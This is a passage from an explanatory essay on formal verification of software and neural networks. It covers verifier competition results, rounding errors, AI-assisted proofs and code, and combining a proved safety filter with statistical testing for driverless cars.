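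The proofs eliminated the errors they covered. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate source code into machine code, on randomly generated programs and found errors in every one. In CompCert, a largely verified compiler, the errors were in unverified parts. After CompCert's developers fixed these, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no further wrong translations. The tests provided evidence that the proof's assumptions held in practice, which the proof itself could not.

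For neural networks, the most awkward assumption is exact arithmetic, which many verifiers rely on even though computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because this format can't store 100,000,001 exactly. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

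*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. The organizers scored the tools twice, first accepting only exact violations as counterexamples, then also accepting near misses within a millionth. The number of answers judged wrong rose from 62 to 495. Most of these came from SobolBox, whose developer doesn't claim that its positive results are proofs, but the total for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58.

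The 2026 rules no longer let a near-counterexample overturn another tool's proof. This makes the scoring consistent, but the organisers' reference computer also rounds its calculations, so it can't settle the closest cases. PyRAT, which finished third, accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers can also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the 2026 competition, gave 2,637 correct answers and 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, and 1,947 of its correct answers were proofs. If every wrong proof was detected, the zero-failure rule would limit Vibecheck's rate of wrong proofs on similar problems to about 0.15% at 95% confidence. But a wrong proof is usually detected only when another tool finds a counterexample.

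Anyone who relies on such a tool therefore relies partly on its test record. An independent checker would remove most of this weakness, as it does for ordinary formal proofs. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal. It is also hard to join a result about a network to a proof about the rest of a system. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network in a proof assistant, a program for building and checking proofs, may crash the assistant, since even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters.

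### How AI has changed the cost

Proofs used to take a great deal of expert work. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that the proof of an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

AI now does much of this work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week. The mathematician Michael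 Rubinstein ran his own computer checks and confirmed both versions and the proof's extension to the generalised hypothesis (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

That extension completes the justification for Miller's original primality test, which relied on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. But encryption software has little reason to switch to Miller's test, because testing with random bases is far faster and its chance of error is already lower than the hardware's.

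AI also writes programs together with their proofs. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes Forge, a system by Wei and colleagues in which a language model writes code and three separate verifiers check it. All 15 runs ended with fully verified code, after a median of two attempts. With only 15 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, but a failed run mainly wastes time, because developers can see that the code didn't pass. The article overstates the demand for proof when it says regulators require machine-checkable evidence under DO-178C. Certifiers let developers meet that standard through requirements, reviews and tests.

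Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, is largely the work of AI. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, whose methods draw on years of published research.

Stating the right property has not become easier in the same way. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis means, and Lean's library already contained a one-sentence definition of it. Nobody has a comparable definition of safe driving or harmless advice. *Formal methods + AI*, an article by the formal verification company Galois, calls specifications perhaps the hardest part of verifying a learned model. Developers turn to machine learning for tasks they can't describe exactly, such as recognising cracked welds.

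AI can suggest a specification, but a proof can't show that the suggestion matches what people want. In the competition, for example, the sentence classifiers' designers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted the versions into numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier can prove that the classifier classifies every point in the box the same way, but the box may leave out other rewordings and include unrelated sentences.

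Models of the world also still take a lot of work to build. Galois gives the example of an automatic insulin pump. The pump measures glucose and records how much insulin it has delivered, but it doesn't measure meals, exercise or hormones, which also affect the patient. A faster theorem prover doesn't provide that information, so engineers still have to collect data on patients and decide how much variation to allow. The resulting limits on the model's error are usually statistical.

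### Dividing the work between proof and tests

Developers can use a proof for the part of a problem they can specify and a random sample for the rest. For the image classifier with a proved share of 66.0%, for example, the developers ran the verifier on 10,000 test images. If those images are a fresh random sample, the Clopper-Pearson method shows with 95% confidence that at least 65% of new images from the same source will get a right answer that no permitted pixel change can alter. The sample is needed only to account for which images turn up, because the proofs cover every permitted change an attacker could make to them. Images on which the verifier ran out of time count as failures, so a faster verifier could raise the guaranteed share without changing the network.

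Walker and Lomuscio apply a related idea to learning theory, using the results of neural-network verification to tighten PAC bounds.

When a learned system controls a machine, developers can put a small proved program between the system and the controls. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* suggests this for driverless cars. A neural network drives, and a simple program blocks any action that breaks Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for how a car must behave to avoid causing a crash.

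One rule sets the distance to the car ahead. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car behind may take up to half a second to react and may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time. It then brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more, while the car in front brakes at 8 at most. The car behind travels at most 10.25 metres before it brakes and 36.75 metres while braking, and the car in front travels at least 25 metres, so a gap of 22 metres is always enough.

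The proof holds only if the numbers in it are correct. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of about 40 metres, and a program that enforces only 22 metres will allow a crash.

In reply to the proposal, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich argued that safety in an open world can't be proved, because a car will meet things its designers never imagined, such as toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of personal transport. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce the assumptions. The proposal's author adopted the phrase in the title but defended the narrower aim of a car that doesn't cause accidents. That aim leaves out much of what the death rate measures. According to Zipper, Waymo was not directly responsible for either of its two known fatal crashes, so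 a car could have the same record and still meet this specification.

Suppose the neural network proposes a dangerous action at most once in 1,000 hours. The blocking program has its own sensors, which give it wrong information at most once in 10,000 checks. A proof shows that the program stops every dangerous action when its information is right. If the network's errors and the sensor errors are independent, the rate at which dangerous actions get through is at most

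10^−3 × 10^−4 = 10^−7 per hour,

or once in 10 million hours. To support both limits with 95% confidence overall, the developers can give each test half of δ. They then need about 3,700 hours without a dangerous proposal and 36,900 sensor checks without an error. Testing the complete car for the same result would take 30 million hours without a failure.

Nearly all of this saving comes from assuming that the two kinds of error are independent. Suppose both happen only in heavy rain, which falls 1% of the time. In heavy rain, the network proposes a dangerous action once in 10 hours, and the sensors are wrong once in 100 checks. Dangerous actions then get through once in 100,000 hours overall, a hundred times as often as calculated, even though both measured rates are correct.

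The developers could avoid the assumption by checking the sensors only at moments when the network proposes something dangerous. But such moments arise once in 1,000 hours, so collecting 36,900 of them would take about 37 million hours, longer than testing the whole car. The developers could simulate such moments instead, if they trusted the simulator to reproduce how rain affects both systems.

If the developers tested the blocking program together with its sensors, the same 36,900 checks would limit the failure rate of both without a proof. The proof becomes valuable when the sensors are so reliable that program bugs would be the main danger, and those bugs would be too rare to find by testing. It also still holds when traffic changes or someone tries to provoke a crash, because the program's logic is correct for every sequence of inputs. The limit on the sensors' failure rate applies only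 to the tested conditions, so the sensors need new tests whenever conditions change.
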